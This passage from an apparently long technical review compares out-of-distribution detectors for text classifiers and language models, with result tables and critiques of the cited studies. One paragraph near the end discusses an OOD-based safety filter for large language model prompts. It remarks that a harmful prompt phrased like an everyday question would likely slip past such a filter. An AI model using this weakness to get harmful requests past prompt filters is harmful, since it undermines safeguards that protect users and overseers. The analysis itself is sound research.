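| KNN | 80.1 | 92.9 | 96.6 | 92.3 | 67.6 |
| ViM | 79.9 | 89.2 | 98.1 | 91.2 | 60.7 |
| Energy | 77.6 | 84.8 | 95.7 | 81.3 | 60.1 |
| ReAct | 77.5 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 81.7 | 60.0 |
| GradNorm | 77.2 | 81.8 | 95.2 | 72.2 | 60.5 |
| MSP | 74.2 | 74.8 | 93.0 | 81.9 | 59.0 |
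| KL-Matching | 62.9 | 54.0 | 78.2 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
| DICE | 58.2 | 60.9 | 53.3 | 47.8 | 51.2 |

Held-out news classes were hard for every detector. KNN's FPR95 was 73.9% and ViM's was 71.5%. KNN's lead over MSP was much larger than the variation between seeds, which was 0.3 points or less for both methods. With the same news classifiers, it was easy to detect texts in other languages, where KNN reached 99.6, and whole IMDB film reviews, where it reached 99.8.

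ReAct stayed within 0.7 points of energy on all 20 tests. Energy, ReAct and GradNorm all beat MSP on every pair of newsgroup domains. When only the source of the reviews changed, energy fell slightly below MSP, ReAct roughly matched MSP, and GradNorm was 5.5 to 14.4 points worse. Only KNN and ViM clearly beat MSP under both kinds of shift. This broadly fits the argument that confidence doesn't reflect the background, while embeddings may retain it.

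The last column shows the results of an artificial test. Baran and colleagues made fake headlines of the original lengths by drawing words at random from each news category. With words from the classifier's own categories, the best AUROC was 67.6. With words from the held-out categories, KNN reached 88.7, which is higher than its score on the real held-out headlines. Baran and colleagues conclude that the classifier still behaves much like a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. A detector can therefore accept unreadable text if the words are familiar.

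### Why some detectors fail

The eight detectors work on embeddings, probabilities and gradients, which are continuous in text networks as well as image networks. None of them alters its input, so the discreteness of text cannot explain these results, including DICE's failure. Discreteness is a good reason for ODIN's absence, because ODIN perturbs its input.

A better possible explanation is the kind of activation that transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa produce. DICE was designed for image networks whose last activations are never negative, whereas a RoBERTa embedding contains both positive and negative numbers. Suppose one of those numbers is +1 for every positive review and −1 for every negative review, and its weight in the positive logit is 1. If the two labels are equally common, its average contribution over the ID data is zero, so DICE deletes the most useful weight in the layer.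 ReAct might be affected less. RoBERTa rescales each embedding to a standard spread, which could leave few unusually large values for ReAct to clip. That would explain why ReAct's results are so close to those of the energy score. Both explanations are conjectures, because Baran and colleagues did not examine the activations.

The formula for KL-Matching suggests a more specific fault. Suppose the template for "positive" gives that label a probability of 0.98, because most positive reviews get nearly 1 and a few get much less. A review with a probability of 0.95 has a divergence of 0.016 from the template, while one with 0.9999 has a divergence of 0.020, so KL-Matching scores the more typical review as more anomalous. The FPR95 figures fit this explanation. When classifiers trained on IMDB received Yelp reviews, KL-Matching had an AUROC of 32.0 and MSP had 76.0, yet both had an FPR95 of 92.3%.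 If ID texts are the positive class, the FPR95 threshold lies among the least confident texts, which both scores rank in the same order, and KL-Matching misorders only the confident texts.

On reviews from a new source, GradNorm did worse than MSP every time because its formula includes the size of the embedding as a factor. With two labels, the other factor equals 2 · MSP − 1, which ranks texts exactly as MSP does, so only the embedding size can make the two detectors differ.

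Baran and colleagues compared types of shift, but their design does not isolate the effect of shift type. The newsgroup classifiers have four or five labels, while the sentiment classifiers have two. The newsgroup posts average more than 200 words in every domain, while the reviews range from about ten words to 231. The advantage of energy over MSP could depend on any of these differences.

The study attributes ViM's weak spots to text length. When the classifier had trained on headlines of about ten words, ViM scored 96.0 on the equally short SST-2 sentences but only 90.6 on IMDB, where even MSP scored 96.6. Its FPR95 on IMDB was 86.5%, compared with 0.2% for KNN. ViM was similarly weak on IMDB and Yelp when the classifier had trained on SST-2, but it had no problem when the training and test sets were swapped. The pattern is suggestive, but the study did not test whether ViM recovered when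 the long reviews were cut to ten words.

The results may also have a cause unrelated to text. Baran and colleagues left every hyperparameter (a setting that the developer chooses, such as k in KNN) at the value recommended in the original image paper, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the results. It could matter a great deal for DICE, where the developer sets how many weights to delete, and for ReAct, where the developer sets a cut-off. It matters much less for KL-Matching, which has no such setting. KNN did best even with an untuned k, so tuning could only have helped it. Better settings may be hard to find in practice, since choosing them usually requires examples of OOD texts, and these detectors are meant for developers who have none.

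### Mahalanobis distance and the hidden layers

Baran and colleagues' comparison omits Mahalanobis distance, which other studies have applied to text. Podolskiy and colleagues studied it in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021). Colombo and colleagues credit them with the best results on transformer encoders at the time and use the method as their strongest baseline. According to Colombo and colleagues, both studies found that scores using the training embeddings generally beat those using only the classifier's output.

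Colombo and colleagues trained classifiers on 20 Newsgroups, IMDB, SST-2 and TREC, a set of short questions sorted by the kind of answer they need. They tested the classifiers on texts from other datasets, including image captions and sentences from a translation corpus. They used BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), each with three seeds and several stages of fine-tuning, and averaged the results over 1,440 configurations.

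Their own detector, TRUSTED, averages a text's embeddings over all layers of the encoder, while most earlier work on text used only the last layer. It also replaces Mahalanobis distance with depth, a measure of how central the text is among the training texts of the predicted label. To compute depth, TRUSTED projects the embeddings onto a random direction and finds the share of those training texts on each side of the new text. It takes the smaller share and averages it over many directions. A text with 40% of the training texts on one side and 60% on the other gets 0.4 for that direction, and a text beyond all of them gets 0. Computing depth requires no Gaussian assumption or inverse covariance matrix.

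Each cell below gives the average AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets.

| Encoder | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | TRUSTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.6 (46.4) | 89.7 (45.5) | 95.9 (15.9) | 97.4 (12.6) |
| DistilBERT | 88.2 (51.6) | 88.1 (50.3) | 94.1 (21.6) | 97.3 (14.1) |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 (39.1) | 91.7 (39.2) | 91.7 (21.6) | 96.3 (19.1) |
| All three | 89.7 (45.5) | 89.9 (44.9) | 93.8 (19.8) | 97.0 (15.4) |

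On RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance and energy tie on AUROC, but the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance is little more than half that of energy. Colombo and colleagues say that MSP and energy perform as well as Mahalanobis distance on this model and need no training data. The FPR95 results do not support the claim of equal performance. A few datasets on which Mahalanobis distance fails badly could lower its average AUROC even if it is the better detector on the others.

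Neither of TRUSTED's changes, scoring by depth and averaging the layers, is enough by itself. On the last layer alone, depth scored 92.6, slightly below Mahalanobis distance at 93.8. Averaging the layers raised the score for depth to 97.0 but lowered the score for Mahalanobis distance to 81.2. Colombo and colleagues suggest that averaged embeddings fit a Gaussian badly, which would harm Mahalanobis distance but not a rank-based score like depth.

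TRUSTED's lead was largest for classifiers trained on SST-2 (93.8 against 86.3). For those trained on TREC, Mahalanobis distance scored higher than TRUSTED (99.0 against 97.6). All these scores are high partly because the tests use entire other datasets as OOD data. They give little indication of how well the detectors handle unseen classes that resemble the known ones, a task on which Baran and colleagues found every detector weak.

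### Distance without a classifier

Text anomaly detection benchmarks are related but use no classifier. A pretrained language model turns each text into an embedding, and a detector looks for unusual embeddings without using labels. MSP and energy do not apply because there are no classifier logits, so these benchmarks can show how well distance-based detectors work on newer embeddings, but not whether they beat confidence-based ones.

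In *NLP-ADBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) converted eight classification datasets for anomaly detection by treating one class as the anomaly and keeping only a small share of it. They fitted 19 methods on normal texts only. Sixteen combined one of eight detectors with embeddings from either BERT or OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and the other three worked on the text directly.

Combining OpenAI embeddings with LUNAR, a neural network that learns from the distances between a point and its neighbours, gave the best results on five of the eight datasets. On AG News, with world news stories as the anomalies, this combination scored 92.3, compared with 76.9 for LUNAR with BERT embeddings. The local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours, scored 89.1 on the same dataset with OpenAI embeddings.

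No method was best on every dataset. DATE, a network trained to recognise tampered words, was best on both spam datasets. On text messages it scored 94.0, compared with 71.9 for LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings. Spam often contains odd spellings and phone numbers, so a method that works on individual tokens has an advantage. Small differences in the results table may be unreliable, because some entries for different methods are identical to four digits, such as those for LOF and another detector, ECOD, on email spam with OpenAI embeddings.

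Li and colleagues attribute the gain over BERT partly to the larger number of dimensions (3,072 instead of 768). The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of dimensionality from that of embedding quality. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao (2025) emphasises embedding quality and finds that, with embeddings from large language models, deep-learning detectors have no advantage over simple ones such as KNN. LUNAR's success does not necessarily contradict this, since LUNAR relies on neighbour distances and Li and colleagues did not test plain KNN.

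*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested every combination of eight embedding models and eight detectors on spam, fake news and offensive language. At default settings, KNN and another neighbour-based method, INNE, were the most robust overall. On spam text messages, though, KNN scored far below chance with OpenAI's three embedding models, with AUROCs between 17.0 and 32.1. ECOD, which measures how extreme each number in an embedding is, reached 88.2 with one of those models.

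The cause is probably the fit set, the examples from which a detector estimates what is normal. Cao and colleagues leave the anomalies in this set and observe that spam forms compact clusters. The nearest neighbours of a spam message are therefore other spam messages, so its distance to them is small and it looks normal. LOF has the same weakness. With text-embedding-3-large, it scored 47.2 in this benchmark and 78.6 in *NLP-ADBench*, which fits its detectors only on normal texts and uses a slightly different version of the same dataset. An airline that fitted KNN on unfiltered past requests would have this problem with requests for meal vouchers if enough customers had made them.

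Offensive language was hard to detect for a different reason. AUROC rarely exceeded 60, whichever embedding and detector were combined, and Cao and colleagues found the offensive tweets scattered among the ordinary ones. General-purpose embeddings mostly separate texts by subject and style, and an insult can share both with harmless messages.

### Judging the detectors one by one

Near-OOD inputs are a problem for image detectors on images as well as on text, so saying that the detectors "transfer poorly" to text can mislead by implying that they did better on images. *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023) lists the two best detectors on each of eight tests in the shared image benchmark. KNN and ViM are the best two on five of these tests, and Baran and colleagues also found them to be the best two. On ImageNet, a large collection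 of photographs, KNN had the highest AUROC for near-OOD images, 80.8, which is very close to its 80.1 on held-out news classes. The networks and tests are too different for this similarity to mean much.

Szyc and colleagues also give a reason to distrust close rankings. They fine-tuned BERT on three of the four AG News topics, held out science and technology, and repeated this with eight seeds. Accuracy on the known topics hardly moved, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points around 97.5%. Detection varied enormously:

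| Detector | Mean AUROC | Gap between best and worst seed |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 79.2 | 14.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.1 | 8.3 |
| Energy | 72.5 | 23.2 |
| MSP | 71.1 | 35.7 |

Each of these four detectors came first among the seven in the study for at least one seed. Szyc and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of modelling high-dimensional embeddings. This fits one of their image tests, where KNN varied by 50 points and MSP by about 3. On text, however, distance scores vary less than confidence scores, so the explanation does not carry over, even though Szyc and colleagues describe the conclusions as the same.

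Distance scores are the main exception to the poor transfer of image detectors to text. The evidence is strongest for KNN, which ranked first or second in nearly all of Baran and colleagues' tests and had the highest average on AG News. The evidence for Mahalanobis distance is nearly as strong on BERT, but weaker on RoBERTa when judged by AUROC alone. ViM is accurate when texts are similar in length, but risky for a classifier trained on short texts that may receive long ones.

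Energy transfers in part, improving on MSP for unseen topics without extra computation but making almost no difference when only the source changes. ReAct does not measurably improve Energy on RoBERTa. GradNorm helps detect unseen topics but hurts detection of reviews from new sources. DICE and KL-Matching transfer poorly at their published settings, and tuning could plausibly change that only for DICE. These comparisons provide no evidence about ODIN.

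Even distance scores work better when the new class is farther from the old ones. KNN averaged 96.6 when a whole newsgroup domain was left out of training, but in Balachandran's test, which left out only the Mac hardware group, neither distance score exceeded 57.

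## Controlled experiments on the type of shift and on fine-tuning

The comparisons of existing detectors leave it unclear why one score beats another, because the datasets in each pair differ in text length, subject and number of labels at once. Several groups have tried to vary one factor at a time. Some changed the kind of shift and kept the classifier fixed, while others kept the test data fixed and changed how the encoder was trained.

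### Confidence against perplexity

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues used real text to test their factorisation's prediction that a classifier's confidence misses changes in the background. They fine-tuned two models of similar size on the same ID texts: RoBERTa as a classifier, which scored texts by MSP, and GPT-2 as a language model, which scored them by perplexity.

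Two of their 14 pairs are semantic shifts, made by holding out classes of News Category and of DBPedia, a collection of Wikipedia texts in 14 classes. The remaining 12 are background shifts. They consist of every ordered pair among SST-2, IMDB and Yelp, and every ordered pair among the sentence-pair datasets SNLI, MNLI and RTE. (RTE has two labels instead of three, so its pairs also involve some semantic change.) Nine of the 14 results, with AUROC multiplied by 100, are:

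| ID → OOD | Shift | Perplexity | MSP | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, top five classes → other classes | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 | – |
| DBPedia, four classes → other classes | Semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 | – |
| SST-2 → Yelp | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| SST-2 → IMDB | Background | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 |
| IMDB → Yelp | Background | 77.9 | 67.1 | −0.1 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | Background | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
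| SNLI → MNLI | Background | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 |
| RTE → SNLI | Background | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |
| MNLI → RTE | Background | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |

MSP won both semantic pairs, and perplexity won 11 of the 12 background pairs, all except MNLI → RTE.

The last column helps explain why MSP does much better on some background shifts than on others. MSP scored between 75.6 and 85.9 on the five pairs where the classifier's accuracy fell by more than six points, and between 45.1 and 67.1 on the other seven. Arora and colleagues note that a well-calibrated classifier should stay confident when its answers on the new data are correct, which leaves no drop in confidence for MSP to detect. A developer who wants warnings about wrong answers, regardless of where a text came from, may therefore find MSP more useful than its AUROC suggests.

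The experiment is a limited test of the theory. The two scores it compares come from different networks, RoBERTa, which was trained on the labels, and GPT-2, which was not. It also has only two semantic pairs.

Perplexity's advantage on background shifts also depends on the datasets. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on toxicity classifiers, using tweets and Wikipedia comments (the Jigsaw dataset). At a threshold that accepted 95% of the ID texts, perplexity wrongly accepted 94.5% of the comments when the classifier had trained on tweets, and 96.8% of the tweets when it had trained on the comments. A random score would accept 95%. MSP was hardly better, at 89.8% and 96.3%.

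### Adding background and removing classes

Whole datasets differ in many ways, so Arora and colleagues also built shifts whose size they could control. For the background shift, they appended unrelated text to SST-2 sentences, using Wikipedia articles for the ID group and online comments for the OOD group. The sentences that carried the sentiment came from the same source in both groups. As the added text grew from 25 to 200 words, perplexity detected the difference better, while MSP responded much less.

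The semantic shift experiment began with the 40 largest News Category classes as ID and moved them to the OOD side ten at a time. MSP improved as more classes moved, while perplexity changed less. This agrees with the prediction, but moving classes also makes the classifier's task easier. A classifier with ten classes is probably more confident on its own ID texts than one with 40, which would raise the AUROC of MSP even if the OOD texts were no stranger than before.

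### Tests that defeat both scores

Challenge datasets contain examples that target a known weakness of classifiers. Arora and colleagues used eight of them. Perplexity's failures on repetitive text account for two, and the other six produced these AUROCs:

| Challenge set | What changes | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited IMDB | People change a review as little as possible to reverse its label | 53.5 | 63.7 |
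| HANS | Templates produce sentence pairs that share most of their words but where one does not follow from the other | 98.3 | 55.0 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" follows the second sentence | 44.5 | 60.5 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" follows the second sentence | 42.4 | 61.7 |
| Spelling errors | One word of the first sentence has a spelling error | 43.9 | 57.7 |
| Numerical reasoning | The answer turns on numbers | 27.5 | 75.8 |

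The first row uses a classifier trained on IMDB, and the rest use one trained on MNLI.

Confidence fails most clearly on HANS. In MNLI, two sentences that share many words often have the same meaning, so a classifier can learn to treat shared words as evidence that one sentence follows from the other. The sentences in HANS share words but differ in meaning, and the classifier is confident and wrong. Perplexity detects HANS almost perfectly because its templates read unlike ordinary MNLI sentences. It fails on the short additions, which change the text too little. Its result on spelling errors is surprising, because a misspelled word should be less predictable than a correct one.

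A low AUROC is not always a fault here. An edited IMDB review is still a film review with a correct label, and adding "and true is true" does not change whether one sentence follows from another, so a classifier should label both kinds of input.

### Unsupported requests from inside the domain

The voucher request in the airline example is harder to detect than a request for a film recommendation, because it concerns the same trip and uses much of the same vocabulary. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, measured the effect of this similarity on the banking and credit card domains of CLINC150, which have 15 intents each. In each domain, they trained on ten intents and held out five that they chose because they resembled the others. They held out "bill due", for example, but trained on "bill balance".

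They compared these requests with the unsupported requests that Larson and colleagues had collected for the whole dataset. They inspected 100 of Larson's requests and found that only four were about banking and none concerned credit cards. A request that is near-OOD for an assistant with 150 intents can be far-OOD for a bank's assistant with ten.

Each classifier was trained on only five examples per intent, and the detector was a threshold on MSP. With RoBERTa in the banking domain, the classifier handled 83.8% of the supported requests correctly in both tests. It identified 97.0% of the unrelated requests as unsupported, but only 78.4% of the similar ones.

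Zhang and colleagues also report a fall in precision, the share of flagged requests that really were unsupported, from 92.9% to 78.6%. This gap is misleading because the test set has 1,000 unrelated requests but only 350 similar ones. The percentages imply about 75 false alarms among the 500 supported requests in each case, and the same number of false alarms gives a lower precision when there are fewer unsupported requests to find.

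A larger set of closely related intents was harder. BANKING77 contains 77 banking intents, and Zhang and colleagues held out 27 at random. RoBERTa recognised 83.1% of the unsupported requests but handled only 43.0% of the supported ones correctly. With ten examples per intent, the figures were 79.1% and 59.7%.

To find out whether shared words caused the confusion, they hid the five words that each pair of confused intents most often had in common, this time using a classifier trained on all the available examples. Most of the confusion remained. One request about when a bill was due retained little beyond "what day" and "my water", and RoBERTa assigned it to "bill balance" with a confidence of 0.84. Removing the obvious keywords therefore isn't enough to make confidence fall. The test doesn't show that the classifier ignores meaning, because a person might also guess that the request was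 about a bill. RoBERTa was also more confident on the similar unsupported requests after training on the full set than after training on five examples per intent.

### What pretraining and a second loss add

Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) compared pretrained transformers with older text encoders on the same test data. The older encoders included LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time. With MSP as the score, the pretrained transformers were better at detecting texts from other datasets, and many of the older models were frequently worse than chance.

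Many errors remained despite the improvement. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, applied the same method to RoBERTa-large. An SST-2 classifier wrongly accepted an average of 61.3% of texts from other tasks at the threshold that accepted 95% of SST-2 sentences. They changed the fine-tuning to reduce this error rate.

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, a loss that falls when the classifier gives the correct label a higher probability. Zhou and colleagues add a contrastive loss, which acts directly on the distances between embeddings. For two texts with embeddings hᵢ and hⱼ, their version adds

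‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² if the labels are the same

max(0, ξ − ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²) if the labels differ

The margin ξ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the current training batch. If ξ is 4, two texts from different classes add 3 to the loss when their squared distance is 1 and nothing when it is 5. Training uses no OOD texts. It pulls each class into a compact cluster and pushes the clusters apart, in the hope that a text from an unknown class will land between them.

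The result depended heavily on the score and the OOD data. Each cell below gives AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets. ID texts are the positive class.

| OOD data | Score | Cross-entropy only | With the margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tasks, average of four ID datasets | MSP | 94.1 (35.0) | 93.0 (33.7) |
| Other tasks, average of four ID datasets | Mahalanobis | 98.5 (7.3) | 99.5 (1.7) |
| One held-out class of 20 Newsgroups | Mahalanobis | 77.2 (74.1) | 78.5 (72.7) |
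| One held-out class of TREC | Mahalanobis | 75.5 (56.1) | 76.6 (61.3) |

Zhou and colleagues call the results on other tasks near-perfect, which is fair for Mahalanobis distance. They acknowledge that no method they tried reached an AUROC of 80 on the held-out classes. A different contrastive loss, which other researchers designed to improve classification, generally did not help and raised the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 7.3% to 10.5%.

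The margin loss can also make a detector reject text that the classifier can handle, which Zhou and colleagues' tests could not reveal. They do not count IMDB reviews as OOD for an SST-2 classifier, because the classifier can label them. Chen and colleagues do count them, and tested the same loss on that pair. Mahalanobis distance accepted 91.3% of IMDB reviews after ordinary fine-tuning and only 32.6% with the margin loss. Chen and colleagues record this as a large improvement, but by Zhou and colleagues' definition the detector got worse, because it now rejects most of a set of reviews that the classifier can usually label correctly.

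### Leaving the encoder alone

If adding a loss can improve fine-tuning, fine-tuning may also do harm that nobody had measured. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) compared distance-based detectors fitted to the embeddings of a frozen RoBERTa, which had not been trained on the ID data, with the same detectors after fine-tuning. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, with cross-entropy as the fine-tuning loss.

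| ID → OOD | KNN, frozen | KNN, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, frozen | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups → IMDB | 1.9 | 29.2 | 1.2 | 20.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups → CLINC150 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 18.9 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 21.0 | 74.1 | 0.4 | 61.8 |
| News Category → held-out classes | 84.5 | 46.5 | 93.9 | 46.7 |

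The subtitle of Uppaal and colleagues' paper calls pretrained models near perfect for out-of-domain detection. This holds when the OOD texts come from a different dataset, whether or not the task changes, but not when the unseen classes come from the same news source. In that case, the frozen encoder is the worst of the models tested, and Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 55.0, close to chance.

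They measured the angles between class centres to explain this. In the frozen encoder, the centres of the news classes are about 3 degrees apart, so the whole dataset forms one tight cluster. A post from a different website falls outside the cluster, but a headline about an unseen topic falls inside it. After one epoch of fine-tuning (one pass through the training data), the centres are about 89 degrees apart, which leaves empty space between the classes where an unseen class can land. But texts from other datasets can land there too, nearer to the known classes than before.

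Detection worsens as fine-tuning continues. When Uppaal and colleagues continued RoBERTa's pretraining on the newsgroup posts and then fine-tuned it, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on RTE fell from 95.5 after one epoch to 91.9 after ten, although accuracy on the newsgroups rose. They recommend stopping early. With the encoder frozen and only the last layer trained, the best accuracy was 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. A developer who wants the frozen encoder's detection therefore has to run it alongside a fine-tuned one to classify the text.

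The improvement on held-out news classes is well supported, but its size depends on the choice of classes. Three studies tested KNN with a fine-tuned RoBERTa on News Category, and the FPR95 was 46.5% in Uppaal et al., 56.5% in Chen et al. and 73.9% in Baran et al. The most obvious difference between the studies is which classes they held out, though they also trained their classifiers differently.

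### What the encoder loses

Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the two kinds of shift, using more datasets for each. They tested four background shifts and four sets of held-out classes, including ROSTD, a dataset of requests to an assistant. The table below gives the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance, and its last column is their combined score, GNOME.

| Test | Shift | Frozen | Fine-tuned | GNOME |
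|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDB | Background | 0.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | Background | 1.5 | 47.8 | 8.2 |
| Tweets → Jigsaw | Background | 44.4 | 88.5 | 53.4 |
| Jigsaw → tweets | Background | 73.7 | 96.3 | 85.9 |
| News Category | Semantic | 90.1 | 58.2 | 64.8 |
| AG News | Semantic | 87.6 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
| ROSTD | Semantic | 31.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| CLINC150 | Semantic | 73.3 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
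| Average | | 50.3 | 57.4 | 36.5 |

Fine-tuning improved detection of unseen classes in every case that either group tested, often by a wide margin, although the titles of the two papers can give the impression that it is simply bad for detection. The toxicity results also show that the frozen encoder is not always "near perfect", since it accepted 44% of Wikipedia comments as tweets and 74% of tweets as Wikipedia comments. It excels when the two sources differ greatly, as film-review sentences and full reviews do.

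Chen and colleagues propose that fine-tuning erases general properties of a text that do not help to predict its label. To test this, they saved several checkpoints of RoBERTa during fine-tuning on SST-2 and trained two simple classifiers on the embeddings from each. One predicted the length of a sentence, and the other predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning continued, accuracy on SST-2 tended to rise, both properties became harder to predict from the embeddings, and the detection of IMDB reviews got worse.

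Because correlation among the three measurements does not establish a cause, Chen and colleagues also tried three ways of fine-tuning that should preserve more of the pretrained features. All three improved the detection of background shifts, but none came close to the frozen encoder. The most effective one trains the last layer alone before training the whole network. It reduced the average FPR95 on background shifts from 81.0% to 60.3%, compared with 29.9% for the frozen encoder, but raised the average on semantic shifts from 33.9% to 41.6%.

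These interventions make the explanation more credible, but it is still uncertain which features matter. A detector that loses information about text length will score much worse at distinguishing IMDB reviews from SST-2 sentences, although developers rarely want to detect length. The toxicity datasets better show how much fine-tuning harms detection in less artificial cases, and the frozen encoder had a smaller advantage on them.

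Some of the frozen encoder's results also depend on the set-up. Chen and colleagues normally used the embedding of the special token at the start of each text. When they instead averaged the embeddings of all tokens in the first and last layers, the frozen encoder's FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% on unseen classes but rose from 29.9% to 36.0% on background shifts. More than half of its apparent disadvantage on unseen classes therefore came from how they computed the embedding. Results also varied with the choice of encoder. On background shifts, FPR95 was 29.9% for the frozen base version of RoBERTa, 58.7% for the large version and 60.6% for BERT.

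That last comparison makes it hard to say whether larger encoders detect OOD text better. Zhou and colleagues found that larger encoders lowered FPR95 from 21.5% to 13.3% for BERT and from 9.3% to 7.3% for RoBERTa, but their encoders were fine-tuned and their OOD texts came from other tasks. Arora and colleagues found that a larger RoBERTa made MSP much better at separating Yelp from IMDB, and they speculate that the larger model retains some background features. It made little difference on unseen news classes.

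### Using both encoders

Because a developer rarely knows which kind of shift to expect, Chen and colleagues combined the two encoders. GNOME computes the Mahalanobis distance of a text in the frozen encoder, D_pre, and in the fine-tuned one, D_ft. It rescales each by its mean μ and standard deviation σ on ID validation texts and takes the average:

G(x) = ½ · [ (D_pre(x) − μ_pre) / σ_pre + (D_ft(x) − μ_ft) / σ_ft ]

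Without the rescaling, the encoder with larger distances would dominate the score. Averaging weakens a signal that appears in only one encoder. If a book review is four standard deviations from normal in the frozen encoder and zero in the fine-tuned one, its score is 2. This is why GNOME usually does somewhat worse than the better encoder on each test, although its average across tests, 36.5%, is much better than either encoder's.

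When the OOD texts came from other tasks, so that both the background and the semantics changed, GNOME did better than either of its encoders alone, with an average FPR95 of 13.0% against 17.9% for the frozen encoder and 32.3% for the fine-tuned one. Running two networks does not by itself explain the gain, since an ensemble of five fine-tuned encoders still had an FPR95 of 55.4% on the eight main tests.

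### Large language models

All these encoders have at most a few hundred million parameters. The survey *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) describes the arrival of large language models as a significant shift from the field's traditional paradigm. These models are far larger, and most learned to predict the next token rather than fill in missing ones, so results for RoBERTa might not apply to them.

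Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They used the embedding of the last token and scored each text by Mahalanobis distance or by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings. For far-OOD they used datasets from other tasks. For near-OOD they took the banking or travel domain of CLINC150 and held out half of its intents. Without any fine-tuning, the cosine score gave these AUROCs, with FPR95 in brackets:

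| Model | SST-2 → other tasks | 20 Newsgroups → other tasks | Unseen banking intents | Unseen travel intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 99.0 (0.6) | 99.8 (0.0) | 89.1 (58.7) | 88.7 (73.8) |
| LLaMA-13B | 99.0 (0.5) | 99.3 (0.4) | 90.3 (51.4) | 92.2 (73.0) |
| LLaMA-30B | 99.1 (0.9) | 99.5 (0.2) | 91.0 (42.4) | 92.8 (52.3) |
| LLaMA-65B | 99.0 (0.7) | 99.9 (0.0) | 95.6 (20.0) | 97.6 (7.6) |

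The far-OOD columns match what Uppaal and colleagues found with a much smaller model, so a larger model has no room to improve on them. Scale does matter for the unseen intents, where the smallest LLaMA accepts well over half as in-distribution and only the largest performs well without fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to write the name of the correct label, which is closer to what a language model already does than training a new classification layer. They report that this greatly improved near-OOD detection. Detection also resisted the decline that Uppaal and colleagues had seen during training, and could stay stable while accuracy on the ID task rose. The improvement in near-OOD detection matches the pattern in RoBERTa, and the stability suggests that some of the damage comes from the method of fine-tuning. However, they did not test the case in which fine-tuning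 harmed RoBERTa most. Like Zhou and colleagues, they excluded IMDB from the OOD data for SST-2 because the two datasets share a task.

They also conclude that cosine similarity is the best score, which they attribute to the shape of the embedding space. BERT's embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so any two point in similar directions and cosine similarity barely distinguishes them, whereas LLaMA's are spread more evenly. On the frozen models, though, the AUROCs of cosine and Mahalanobis scores differ by at most two points, and neither score is consistently better. Any clear advantage for cosine similarity must therefore come from the fine-tuned models.

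Language models also offer a way to repair perplexity. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses Llama and Mistral models and compares the probability of a text after fine-tuning on the ID data with its probability before:

LR(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_pretrained(x)

The pretrained model approximates the distribution of text in general, so it provides an estimate of the quantity that Li and colleagues say a density score lacks. The ratio should also reduce the problem with repetition. If both models give a repeated phrase a probability of 0.9 per token, the phrase adds the same amount to both terms, and its contribution cancels out. The ratio is less obviously suited to unsupported requests that resemble supported ones, because fine-tuning on requests to book and cancel flights probably makes a request for a meal voucher more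 likely too.

*Trust The Typical* (February 2026) applies OOD detection to the safety of large language models. Such a filter would learn what acceptable prompts look like and flag any that are far from them, so nobody would have to list every possible harmful request. How well this works should again depend on the type of shift. A harmful prompt in a strange format would be comparatively easy to detect, but one phrased like an everyday question is a near-OOD case, like the offensive tweets that detectors struggled with in Cao and colleagues' benchmark. The filter might also wrongly flag harmless prompts on rare subjects or in unusual styles, because these may lie far from the examples it has seen.

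## Training with generated outliers

The detectors described so far rely on classifiers trained only on ID texts. A developer can also train a classifier on text it should not be confident about. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich call this outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, and used real text from sources unrelated to the task. Suitable real text is often hard to find, so many later researchers have generated the outliers instead.

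### A penalty for confidence

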